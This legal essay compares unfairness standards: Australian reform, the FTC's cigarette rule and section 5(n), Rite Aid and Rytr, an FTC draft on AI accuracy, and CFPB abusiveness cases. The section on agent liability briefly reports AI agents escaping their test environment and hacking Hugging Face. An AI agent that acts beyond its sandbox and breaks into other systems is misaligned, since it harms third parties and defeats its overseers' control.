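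The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Countdown is on until unfair is illegal* (2026) welcomed the reform as a major step forward, but business lawyers on a Law Council of Australia committee complained that Parliament gave them too little time to comment. The Bill went to a Senate committee on 14 May, and their submission, *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), is dated 29 May.

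The ban does not yet protect small businesses. Gupta (2026) reports in *Subscription traps and hidden fees will be banned in Australia* that the government asked for views until 10 July on extending it to them and to franchisees. Until it is extended, small-business tenants whose landlord makes them give up a good legal claim must show that the landlord acted unconscionably, unless they can use the separate law that penalises unfair terms in standard contracts.

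## The US Federal Trade Commission's move from morality to costs and benefits

Australia's new ban on unfair trading depends on how a practice affects consumers, not on the trader's conscience. The United States made a similar change decades earlier. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. From 1964 the FTC's criteria for unfairness included immorality. The FTC dropped that criterion in 1980, and in 1994 Congress added a cost-benefit test to the Act.

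### The cigarette-rule criteria

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition, and deliberately left them undefined. A Senate committee thought that even if it wrote twenty unfair practices into the law, businesses could invent others. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court recounted how judges first tried to narrow this power. In 1920 they confined the FTC to practices that threatened competition or that people already regarded as "opposed to good morals", such as fraud and oppression.

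The court had abandoned this limit by 1934, when it let the FTC act against a company that sold penny sweets in lottery-style packs. The sweets were inferior, but some children found extra sweets or a prize in their packs. Any competitor could have copied the scheme, so the company had no unfair advantage in the usual sense. The judges objected that the scheme exploited children, who could not protect themselves.

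In 1964 the FTC set out three criteria for deciding whether a practice is unfair:

1. whether it conflicts with public policy, as found in legislation, court decisions or similar sources;
2. whether it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous";
3. whether consumers, competitors or other businesses suffer substantial injury from it.

Lawyers call these criteria the cigarette rule, because the FTC published them to justify a regulation on cigarette advertising and labelling. According to the law firm Collier Shannon Scott, the regulation never took effect because Congress passed its own version. In a 2003 paper, Beales, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, repeats an office legend that the main author was the 25-year-old Richard Posner, who later became famous for analysing law through economics.

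The criteria owe most of their influence to a footnote in the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson. The company sold trading stamps to shops, which gave them to customers as a bonus to collect and exchange for goods. The FTC ordered the company to stop suppressing independent exchanges where people could swap or sell their stamps. The court held that the FTC may act "like a court of equity" and consider public values beyond those in competition law, and the footnote quoted the three criteria with apparent approval. But the company won, because the FTC had justified its order only by the harm to competition and its lawyers could not substitute harm to consumers on appeal. The court therefore never had to decide whether immorality alone could make a practice unfair.

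### Advertising to children

The FTC became much more active in the 1970s. On 28 February 1978 its members voted unanimously to open a proceeding on television advertising to children (Thain, *The "Seven Dirty Words" Decision*). The proposal would have banned all advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell. It would also have banned advertisements to older children for the foods most harmful to teeth, and made advertisers of other sugary foods pay for health messages (Beales 2004, *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*). According to Beales's earlier paper, the FTC defended the ban partly by calling such advertising immoral, unscrupulous and unethical.

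The next day the *Washington Post* wrote that the proposal would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". TechFreedom's *Thanks FTC, But We Don't Need a National Nanny* reprints passages in which the newspaper accepted warning labels, and perhaps compulsory dental-health advertisements, but objected that a flat ban would make parents less responsible.

Tracy Westen, who ran the proceeding, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that industry raised $16 million to fight it, a quarter of the FTC's budget. Even cigarette companies joined in, because they expected to be next. In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which briefly shut the agency, and barred it from basing a children's advertising rule on unfairness. The FTC ended the proceeding in 1981.

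Beales thinks Congress was reacting to a gross overreach. The law professor Luke Herrine disagrees, arguing in *The Folklore of Unfairness* (2021) that the FTC's initiatives were popular and that the businesses whose profits they threatened led the backlash. Congress had encouraged the FTC to regulate children's advertising before turning against the idea.

Westen's account supports parts of both stories. He blames politics first, but he also admits that his staff could not draft a workable rule. They had good evidence that children aged six and under do not understand what advertising is for. But young children mostly watched the same programmes as everyone else, and they made up about half the audience of only one programme. To cover Saturday morning television, the ban would have had to apply wherever young children made up 19 percent of the audience, even though about four in five viewers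 would have been older. The staff could not define harmful sweets either, since potato chips turned out to be among the worst foods for teeth.

A rule based purely on harm would have met the same obstacles, so the episode is only weak evidence that "immoral" is too vague for a legal test. The vagueness hurt the FTC mainly in politics. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had suggested that the agency could use its unfairness power against tax cheats and polluters, which made it easy to argue that the power had no limits. Critics still use the phrase "national nanny", as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) does in opposing an FTC proposal on AI systems.

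### The 1980 statement and section 5(n)

On 17 December 1980 the FTC answered its critics in the Unfairness Statement (FTC, 1980), a letter to two senators that all five commissioners signed. The statement made consumer injury the main criterion for unfairness and dropped immorality. The commissioners reasoned that truly unethical conduct almost always also injures consumers or violates public policy, so the moral criterion was "largely duplicative". They added that the FTC had never relied on that criterion alone.

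Congress adopted most of this approach in 1994 as section 5(n) of the FTC Act. The FTC may now declare a practice unfair only if three conditions hold:

- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Substantial injury usually means lost money, though a risk to health or safety can also count. Emotional distress and offence at an advertisement normally do not. The FTC weighs the injury against the practice's benefits, such as lower prices, and against the burden on society of stopping it.

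The condition that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm reflects a belief that they can usually protect themselves by shopping around. The FTC steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. In one older case, a company's workers took customers' furnaces apart and refused to put them back together until the customers bought parts or services.

Section 5(n) also limits arguments from public policy. The FTC may treat an established policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for a finding of unfairness. Under the 1980 statement, a sufficiently clear policy could be enough for such a finding. The statement cited a mail-order firm that sued its customers in courts they could hardly reach. The FTC had stopped this practice by analogy with the constitutional right to due process. It would now have to base such a case mainly on the harm the lawsuits did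 to customers.

### Seven dollars a year

Beales's paper contains a good example of a small loss that counts as substantial. Before 1975, the pest control company Orkin sold lifetime protection against termites for a fixed annual fee. In 1980 it raised the fee on 207,000 of these contracts, although nothing in them allowed it to. Each customer paid about $7 more a year:

207,000 × $7 = $1,449,000 a year

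The increase brought Orkin more than $7.5 million. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $7 a year, but the FTC adds up the losses of all customers, and in 1986 it found the increase unfair. A ban on deception would not have been enough, because Orkin had not deceived anyone when it sold the contracts and had kept its promise for years.

Customers could not have avoided the loss, because they had signed before they had any reason to expect it. If the contracts had stated prominently that the fee would rise by $7 in 1980, Orkin would have collected the same $1,449,000 a year from the same people. But each customer could have compared this offer with a competitor's before signing, so the FTC would probably have treated the loss as reasonably avoidable, and the practice would have been lawful under section 5.

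The same reasoning applies to physical danger. Fuel could spurt from the tanks of International Harvester's tractors, creating a risk of explosion. The accident rate was below 0.001 percent, but the injuries were serious, a warning would have cost the company almost nothing, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger. In 1984 the FTC found the company's failure to warn them unfair. Beales explains that there would have been no violation if buyers had had enough information to avoid the risk.

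But disclosure does not excuse every practice. The 1980 statement says that some precautions, such as hiring an expert to test every product, are too expensive to expect of consumers. Disclosure in small print would also have given Orkin's customers little real opportunity to choose.

### Was the moral test arbitrary?

Beales argues that the older criteria let the commissioners legislate their personal values. Because one criterion could be enough to find a practice unfair, they could condemn it as immoral without asking what consumers gained from it. In one of his examples, FTC staff wanted advertisers of non-prescription drugs to use only the terms another agency required on labels. The staff treated that agency's rules as public policy and did not consider whether other truthful wording would hurt anyone. This is a fair criticism of how the FTC used public policy, but it has little bearing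 on the moral criterion.

The FTC's history makes the charge of arbitrariness harder to prove. If the agency never relied on immorality alone, that criterion cannot have produced many arbitrary decisions. Herrine goes further in *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025) and argues that the FTC never treated the 1964 criteria as a test. The danger Beales describes lay mostly in what a future commission might do, although the children's proposal shows that it was real.

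The claim that the moral criterion was duplicative is also doubtful. It holds for the penny sweets, where many children each lost a little money and could not protect themselves, but it holds less well for conduct that humiliates people without causing them any other loss. Under the 1980 statement, emotional effects might count in an extreme case, but only if someone can also demonstrate tangible injury. The statement mentions harassing late-night calls by debt collectors, which Congress had banned in a separate statute. Without such a statute, a company that degrades its customers may be acting lawfully as long as they lose neither money nor health.

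A larger gap is exploitation to which the victim consents. Most customers of Kobelt, the Australian shopkeeper, understood his terms and could hardly have found credit elsewhere. Under section 5(n), the FTC would have to show that the harm outweighed the value of having credit at all, and it might have succeeded only against the hidden charge on cars. Weighing net harm largely avoids the question of consent that divided the Australian judges, because a bad deal that is better than nothing counts as a benefit. An AI agent that obeyed only section 5(n) could probably run Kobelt's system if it disclosed the charge. Congress has since given financial regulators a separate power to act against "abusive" practices, partly because it found the unfairness power inadequate.

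Beales would answer that an agency should not overrule informed adults. He points out that one could also argue for banning fast food and fast cars as harmful, and thinks only Congress should make such choices. This argument is strong when people have decent alternatives, but weaker when they have none. It does not apply to young children, so for them Beales relies on parents, who can control what their children watch. Westen replies that this reasoning makes it acceptable to deceive a child who has a parent, and asks why industry would spend $15 billion a year on advertising to children if parents made all the decisions.

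The new test still requires value judgments. Someone must decide how to weigh a risk of injury against a lower price, and Beales concedes that such things are hard to compare. Herrine objects that measuring benefits by what people are willing to pay favours those with more money. He wants regulators to protect vulnerable people and prevent harassment, and he believes the wording of section 5(n) leaves room for this.

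Recent practice gives him some support. As far as Herrine can tell, the FTC started no rules based on unfairness alone between 1993 and the start of the Biden administration in 2021. Under Biden, it used the same wording to pursue hidden fees and the sale of data that could reveal people's visits to sensitive places. Its leaders' attitudes therefore seem to have limited the FTC at least as much as the loss of the word "immoral" did.

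### States that kept the older criteria

Most American states have their own laws against unfair or deceptive practices, and many let consumers sue, unlike section 5. An older survey, *The Standard for Determining "Unfair Acts or Practices"*, found general bans on unfair practices in 28 states, including Connecticut, and in Puerto Rico. Only two of these statutes defined the standard, so state courts often used the footnote from *Sperry & Hutchinson*, as an Alaska court did in *O'Neill Investigations*. Herrine reports that many states still use the cigarette rule.

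Connecticut has kept the cigarette rule most openly. Case notes in the Connecticut General Assembly's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023) record a ruling that the rule "is and will remain the operative standard" until the legislature changes it, even though the state's statute tells courts to be guided by the FTC's interpretations and the FTC changed its test in 1980. A practice can be unfair in Connecticut if it strongly meets one of the rule's three criteria or meets all three to a lesser extent. A salesperson who humiliates customers could therefore break Connecticut law even if the customers lose no money.

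Critics want Connecticut to adopt the federal test. In *Is It Time to Extinguish CUTPA's "Cigarette Rule"* (Connecticut Lawyer, 2016), Langer and Daniels argue that the older criteria have stunted the development of the state's unfair trade law. They quote a California court's complaint that an undefined standard of unfairness gives businesses too little guidance and may lead to arbitrary decisions.

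The choice of test changed the result of at least one trial. Car repair shops in Connecticut sued an insurance company, partly over the hourly rates it used to estimate repair costs. The insurer asked the judge to tell the jury only about substantial injury, but the judge explained all three criteria. InsureReinsure, an insurance law website, reports that the jury found no substantial injury on the claim that the insurer steered customers to particular shops, but held the insurer liable for offending public policy. The award was nearly $15 million, according to Law360's *The Cigarette Rule* (2010).

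The shops would have lost under the federal test, which does not allow public policy to be the primary basis for liability. They eventually lost anyway, when Connecticut's supreme court reversed the judgment in 2015. The jury had also relied on the public policy criterion, so the case does not show that immorality alone is enough to win.

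## The FTC's unfairness power applied to algorithms and AI products

Two cases show how the FTC has applied section 5(n)'s test of injury, avoidability and benefits to AI. In 2023 it charged a pharmacy chain with using facial recognition carelessly, and the chain accepted a five-year ban on the technology. In 2024 it charged a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. That company also accepted a ban, but a year later the FTC cancelled it and said the company had never broken the law.

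### One face in 130 shops

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020 to keep suspected shoplifters out. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that the company had put at least tens of thousands of people on a watchlist and trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many of the photos were blurry or badly lit. Cameras scanned everyone who came in, and when the software found a match, employees received an alert on their phones. Most entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The software calculated the likelihood that each match was correct, but the alerts generally didn't include it.

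In five days, a single photo set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country. Another photo, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of those alerts, and every outcome they recorded was a bad match. In one incident, staff called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a photo of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

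The FTC objected that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable precautions against foreseeable mistakes, not that facial recognition in shops is unfair in itself. The charge is therefore much like one of negligence. The company never tested the system's accuracy, although its first supplier had declined in the contract to guarantee it. It also did not check whether the software made more mistakes with women or with Black and Asian customers, as many such systems do. About 80 percent of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. The only risk listed in an internal presentation on expanding the programme was "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

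To show injury, the complaint alleged that employees followed innocent customers around, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or colleagues, and sent them away without their medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the girl was so upset. Much of this harm is humiliation, which normally does not count under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness. The complaint avoided this problem by also listing tangible harms, such as the loss of access to medicine and the risk of wrongful arrest. The FTC would have had a much harder case if staff had only followed Black customers and still sold them everything they wanted.

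Customers could not avoid the system because they did not know about it. Rite Aid had told its staff not to reveal it to customers or the media. The complaint only asserts, in one sentence, that the system's benefits do not outweigh the harm. That is a weak treatment, since less shoplifting could mean lower prices. But Rite Aid had not tracked how often its alerts were wrong, so it would have struggled to show that the system did more good than harm.

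The settlement, which the FTC approved 3–0, bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the photos and any algorithms developed from them. If Rite Aid later uses another system that identifies people by their bodies or faces, it must have proof of the system's accuracy beforehand, notify people in writing when it adds them to a watchlist, and shut the system down if its errors put customers at risk. Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition. Because it settled, no judge decided whether they were true or whether they amounted to unfairness.

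### 39,200 reviews in a month

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that produced unlimited text for $29 a month. One of its 43 functions wrote reviews and testimonials. The FTC's *Complaint* describes a user who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool produced a glowing review by a dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat, details the user had not provided. According to the complaint, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One of them generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of about one every 68 seconds.

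In September 2024, the FTC charged Rytr with giving its customers the means to deceive people and with unfairness. The complaint addressed each part of the unfairness test. It alleged that fake reviews lead people to waste money and take sales from honest businesses, that readers cannot protect themselves because they cannot tell fake reviews from real ones, and that a service producing unlimited false reviews has no legitimate benefits to weigh against this harm. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service that writes reviews, and the FTC made the order final that December.

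Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024) addressed the deception charge in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, writing that under the majority's theory, makers of pencils, paper or word processors would also be liable, since fraudsters can use those too. He accepted that a seller can be liable if a product has no real use except deception, or if the seller knows or has reason to know that a particular customer will use it to break the law. But he saw no evidence of either in this case.

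Holyoak (2024) made the argument about unfairness in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She stressed that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted, so the injury was speculative. She also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits, since a draft saves time and even an inaccurate one can jog the memory. For example, a dog owner who reads in a draft that a shampoo reduces shedding may realise that their own dog has been shedding more, and write that in the review.

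By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that the FTC then had only two members, both Republicans. They voted to cancel the Rytr order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the two dissents. It concludes that the complaint failed the first part of the unfairness test because it did not show that the tool had injured consumers or was likely to. It adds that the complaint would have failed the last part too, because it described the tool as a quick and easy way to write, which contradicted its claim that the tool had no legitimate use. The FTC also gave a political reason, which was that President Trump's AI Action Plan called for it to review its past orders and try to change or cancel those that unduly burden AI innovation.

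### Injury divides the two cases

Consumers could not protect themselves in either case, because a shopper cannot see a secret watchlist and a reader cannot recognise a well-written fake review. The cases differ mainly in the evidence of injury. Rite Aid's employees had acted on the false alerts, often recorded what they did, and received complaints from the customers they had confronted. A Rytr subscriber had to post a draft before it could harm anyone, and the FTC did not show that any subscriber had done so. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, expects the agency to demand evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness again.

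The statute is less strict than that, because it also covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury. It is hard to think of an honest reason to generate 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month, and Holyoak concedes in a footnote that some heavy users' drafts would probably have been fake reviews if used. The FTC's 2025 finding of no likely injury at all was therefore weak. Its argument about benefits was stronger, because the 2024 order banned the function even for someone who wanted help with one honest review. A limit on the number of reviews would have stopped the worst users without a ban.

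The FTC's older criteria would have made the case against Rytr easier. A company that sells unlimited fake-sounding reviews and doesn't ask what they are for is arguably "unscrupulous", even if no one can find a review that was posted. Under section 5(n), this indifference matters only if the FTC can show that injury is likely.

Ferguson's comparison with pencils also works less well for AI. A pencil maker never learns what its customers write, but an AI model processes every request. One Rytr subscriber asked for hundreds of reviews of garage door companies in 13 cities, from Seattle to Port St. Lucie. A capable model could easily infer that this person had not been a customer of every company. If the law held that a provider has "reason to know" what its model could infer, the provider could be liable even on Ferguson's view. An AI agent that refuses illegal acts would then have to refuse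 this subscriber but could still help the dog owner.

### The 2026 draft on accuracy relies on deception

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. An executive order had directed the agency to explain how section 5 applies to developers who alter their models' output because of state laws (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026). The FTC took comments until 31 July.

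The draft argues that consumers reasonably expect truthful and accurate output because AI companies have for years presented their systems, openly or by implication, as giving the best answer they can. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may deceive consumers, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. It may be able to avoid this by telling users plainly what the system prioritises.

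This theory rests on deception, so the FTC would not have to meet the conditions that the Rytr case failed to meet. Ferguson wrote in his dissent that deception requires a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC does not have to show substantial injury or weigh harm against benefits.

Critics of the draft come from several political directions. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, points out that the FTC must still prove a material misrepresentation or omission. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) objects that the FTC offers no evidence of what consumers expect, and that the First Amendment stops the government from correcting what it regards as bias. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, also argue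 that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The free-market R Street Institute shares the agency's worry about a patchwork of state AI laws, but its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) denies that section 5 is a "blank check" for policing the output of algorithms.

Other objections concern discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. Beaudet, writing for the industry group The Digital Chamber, gives the example of facial recognition, which developers have to fine-tune so that it works equally well on Black and white faces. The FTC blamed Rite Aid for neglecting similar work.

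The draft's central argument does not really threaten that kind of work, because software that makes fewer mistakes with Black faces is more accurate. The argument is harder to apply when people disagree about what accuracy means. Suppose a model ranks job applicants by how closely they resemble a firm's past recruits, and the firm used to hire few women. A developer who corrects for this could say the ranking now measures ability better, while the FTC could say it serves an undisclosed goal. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen makes the related argument that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

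Ferguson's earlier position makes the draft harder for him to defend. In 2024 he warned that the Rytr case endangered free speech and said the FTC "should not bend the law to get at AI". The agency he chairs now faces much the same complaint. But one important difference is that the draft concerns what companies lead people to believe about their own products, while the Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a product.

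### Who answers for an AI agent

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had not properly confined to a test environment hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the 2 October column *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan treats this as the moment when the government's message on liability changed. At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson said it was too early for new AI laws and that the FTC would enforce existing ones. He accused companies of describing agents as if they were people to escape liability. He argued that nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone tells it to do.

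O'Keefe and colleagues, by contrast, want the law to impose duties on AI agents directly. The FTC can hold a company responsible without such duties, and under Ferguson's view a company also cannot blame its software. But his example covers only the easy case, in which the agent follows instructions. It gives less guidance when an agent does something nobody asked for, or when one company builds the agent and another gives it the task.

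Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that this creates a de facto federal standard that requires businesses to keep permanent records of who authorised each task and what limits applied. A remark at a conference is not binding, but a company explaining its agent's behaviour to the FTC would want such records.

A few days later, news outlets reported that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models for safety. According to the column, the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. An investigation is not an accusation, and it is unclear from the reports whether the FTC is considering a charge of unfairness or deception.

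Section 5(n)'s general unfairness standard does not require intent, so it could cover harm from AI agents that the more specific laws against hacking miss. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer, and a developer whose agent escapes by accident may not have intended any access. Under Section 5(n), the FTC could argue, as it did against Rite Aid, that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable danger.

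The FTC would still have to show that consumers suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury. A break-in at another company does not prove this by itself, and after the Rytr reversal the agency could hardly rely on harm that might have happened. Deception may be easier to prove if a developer has broken a public promise. Leading developers made safety commitments at the White House that same week, and Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to act if they break them.

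### Has dropping morality made the law more stable?

A test based on costs and benefits does not guarantee stable results when the FTC's leadership changes. The FTC rejected its own complaint against Rytr about 15 months after issuing it, although neither the complaint nor the wording of section 5(n) changed between 2024 and 2025.

The reversal is weak evidence about the test's merits, because Ferguson had already rejected the case as a commissioner before his 2025 vote, and the White House had asked for the review. No court ruled on the charges against either Rytr or Rite Aid. Holyoak warned in her dissent that agencies can use settlements to advance theories that a judge would probably reject. Her warning also applies to the facial recognition case, since a company in financial trouble, as Rite Aid was, has little reason to spend money litigating what counts as *unfair*.

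The test did make the disagreement easier to understand. Holyoak could name a specific fact missing from the Rytr case, and her main objection would be much weaker if a future FTC found a few hundred of the handbag reviews on shopping websites. If the FTC had instead found Rytr "immoral", a commissioner who disliked the finding could have said only that she disagreed. The Australian judges who split over the shopkeeper Kobelt disagreed about how much a poor person's consent should count, and more evidence would probably not have settled that.

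The FTC's leaders have also been able to pursue their wider aims without a moral criterion. Under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency until January 2025, the FTC stretched unfairness to cover a tool that others might misuse. Under Ferguson, it has proposed stretching deception to cover "undisclosed ideological objectives" in AI systems. Each approach reflects a view of what is wrong with the technology industry, and neither follows from the statute's words alone.

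Both leaderships have agreed that the FTC should pursue ordinary deception. In 2024, Ferguson supported the case against DoNotPay, a company accused of deceiving customers about what its AI could do, and when the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, it promised to keep pursuing deceptive claims about AI. Companies that build general-purpose tools have less guidance. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to keep up with laws that change after training, but an agent that read section 5 in 2024 and again in 2026 would have found no change in the text to explain why Rytr could write reviews again.

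## The American ban on abusive financial practices

A bad bargain can pass the FTC's unfairness test if the customer could reasonably have avoided it, or if it leaves the customer better off than no bargain at all. Congress narrowed this gap for consumer finance in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and banned "abusive" practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones.

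Before the crisis, mortgage lenders made loans that many borrowers could never repay, and passed on the risk by selling the loans to investors. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices*, published in 2023, quotes testimony that Sheila Bair gave Congress in 2007, when she chaired the agency that insures American bank deposits. She warned that unfairness could be a restrictive standard, and suggested adding "abusive", which she thought was more flexible, to deal with "some of the practices that make us all uncomfortable". Discomfort is too vague to be a legal test, and Congress wrote a much more exact one.

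### Hiding the terms or exploiting the customer

Under 12 U.S.C. 5531(d), a practice can be abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a financial product or service. It can also be abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions;
- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests when choosing or using the product;
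- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests.

*The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureaus 'Abusive' Standard Early Lessons* points out that the section only stops the CFPB from calling a practice abusive when none of these grounds applies. It is therefore not strictly a definition, but the CFPB has treated any one of the grounds as enough.

In 2016 the CFPB alleged a crude form of interference when it accused the company All American Check Cashing of making its employees count out the customer's money on top of the receipt, so that the customer could not see the fee. Under the 2023 statement, the CFPB can establish interference by showing that confusion was the natural result of a company's actions or that customers really were confused, without proving that the company meant to confuse anyone.

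The ground about lack of understanding goes further, because it can apply even when the company did not cause the customer's mistake and even when the mistake was unreasonable. In 2017 the CFPB took action against Zero Parallel, which sold the details of people looking for loans. Some of the resulting loans were void under state law, but the borrowers did not know this. The CFPB considered it abusive to profit from their ignorance by selling their details.

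Subsection (c) of the statute, which covers unfairness, copies the FTC's test, as the text on FindLaw shows. The injury must be substantial, and benefits must not outweigh it. Subsection (d), which covers abusiveness, contains neither condition. The CFPB concluded that it did not need to prove substantial injury or calculate costs and benefits to show abusiveness, because Congress had already presumed such conduct harmful. The amount of harm still affects what a company has to pay, but even a small advantage can be abusive, and a company cannot excuse itself by showing that its competitors do the same.

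Exploitation can therefore be a wrong in itself, much as it is in equity. The book-up system run by Kobelt, the Australian shopkeeper, would be easier to challenge under this law than under the FTC's test. His customers arguably could not protect their interests because they had no other source of credit, and the CFPB would not have to prove that they would have been better off with no credit. It would still have to show that the advantage he took of them was unreasonable. A judge who respected the customers' choice, as Justice Gageler did, could decide for Kobelt on that ground.

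Under the 2023 statement, one consideration in judging whether an advantage was unreasonable was whether the company would have made the same gain if its customers had understood the product or had been free to go elsewhere. It was also unreasonable, in many circumstances, for a company to profit from its customers' failure or be indifferent to it. This was aimed at products like the mortgages before the crisis, which lenders could sell at a profit even if the borrower was bound to default.

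### A fee for leaving prison

JPay had an exclusive contract to supply prepaid cards holding the money paid to people leaving prison or jail, and it charged fees on the cards. Prisons had previously made these payments in cash or by cheque, without a fee. In October 2021 the CFPB found this practice abusive because JPay had used its exclusive position to charge people for something they used to get free. It counted the entire fee as an unreasonable advantage and, unlike the court in *Frostifresh*, did not leave the company a reasonable profit.

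If JPay had stated its fees clearly, a ban on deception would not have helped, because people with no other way to get their money would still have had to pay the fees. A ban on unfairness might have worked, since many small fees can add up to a substantial injury, as they did for Orkin's termite customers, and people leaving prison could not avoid these. But JPay could then have argued that its cards had benefits, such as being safer to carry than cash. The abusiveness standard let the CFPB focus on how JPay had used its position.

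An earlier case is better evidence that the new standard covers conduct the older ones might not. American Debt Settlement Solutions offered to settle people's debts for a fee. According to the CFPB, it knowingly enrolled customers whose low incomes made them highly unlikely to complete the programme, and collected fees from them anyway. The CFPB sued in May 2013, alleging that the company took advantage of customers who did not understand how long a settlement would take or how much they would spend before seeing any benefit.

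A salesperson could enrol such a customer without saying anything false about the programme. The company could also have answered a charge of unfairness by arguing that customers knew their own income and could have declined. That argument is much weaker against a charge of abusiveness, because the ban on abusive practices protects even people who should have known better. A week after the CFPB sued, a federal court in Florida entered a judgment calling the practice abusive.

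The company had agreed to that judgment, so it shows little about what the CFPB could prove at trial. But judges have refused to dismiss abusiveness claims that companies contested. In 2018, for example, a court in Montana let the CFPB proceed against Think Finance for trying to collect loans that, according to the CFPB, borrowers did not know were void.

Other cases overlap heavily with deception. In 2021 the CFPB alleged that SettleIT, another debt-settlement company, had told customers it would work only in their interests while giving priority to debts owed to its own affiliates. The alleged conduct fits the ground about reliance well, but it was also deceptive because the promise was false.

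### Two policy statements, both withdrawn

The CFPB has changed its approach to abusiveness with each change of president since 2020, but the four grounds in the statute have stayed the same. In February 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, it announced that it would generally challenge conduct as abusive only if the harm to consumers outweighed the benefits. The policy brought back the weighing that Congress had left out of subsection (d). The CFPB rescinded the policy in March 2021, after Joe Biden took office.

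The CFPB issued the replacement on 3 April 2023. Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), a law firm, described it as a significant departure from the earlier policy and pointed out that state attorneys general could use its examples too. It was also the first statement to summarise the CFPB's past cases on abusiveness, so companies could compare their own conduct with those cases.

In May 2025 Russell Vought, then the CFPB's acting director, withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2023 statement (Holland & Knight, 2025). The withdrawal may not be final, because the CFPB was still reviewing which documents to keep (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025).

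According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB generally withdrew the documents in Vought's notice because it no longer wanted to issue guidance, and it did not question their analysis or conclusions. The reasoning in the 2023 statement may therefore still be right, but companies can no longer treat it as the CFPB's official view.

### One new case

The CFPB still has the legal power to act against abusive practices, but it has started almost no new cases of any kind. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report published on 1 December 2026 by the GAO, Congress's audit office, covers the period since the CFPB adopted new priorities in 2025 and 2026. In that period, the CFPB dismissed or withdrew 57 percent of its enforcement cases and closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of companies. It opened one new enforcement case, compared with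 8 to 56 a year previously. It said it made the changes to reduce the burden on business and respect the limits of its authority.

Its staff also shrank by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures. Litigation is holding up a plan to cut the workforce by 67 percent.

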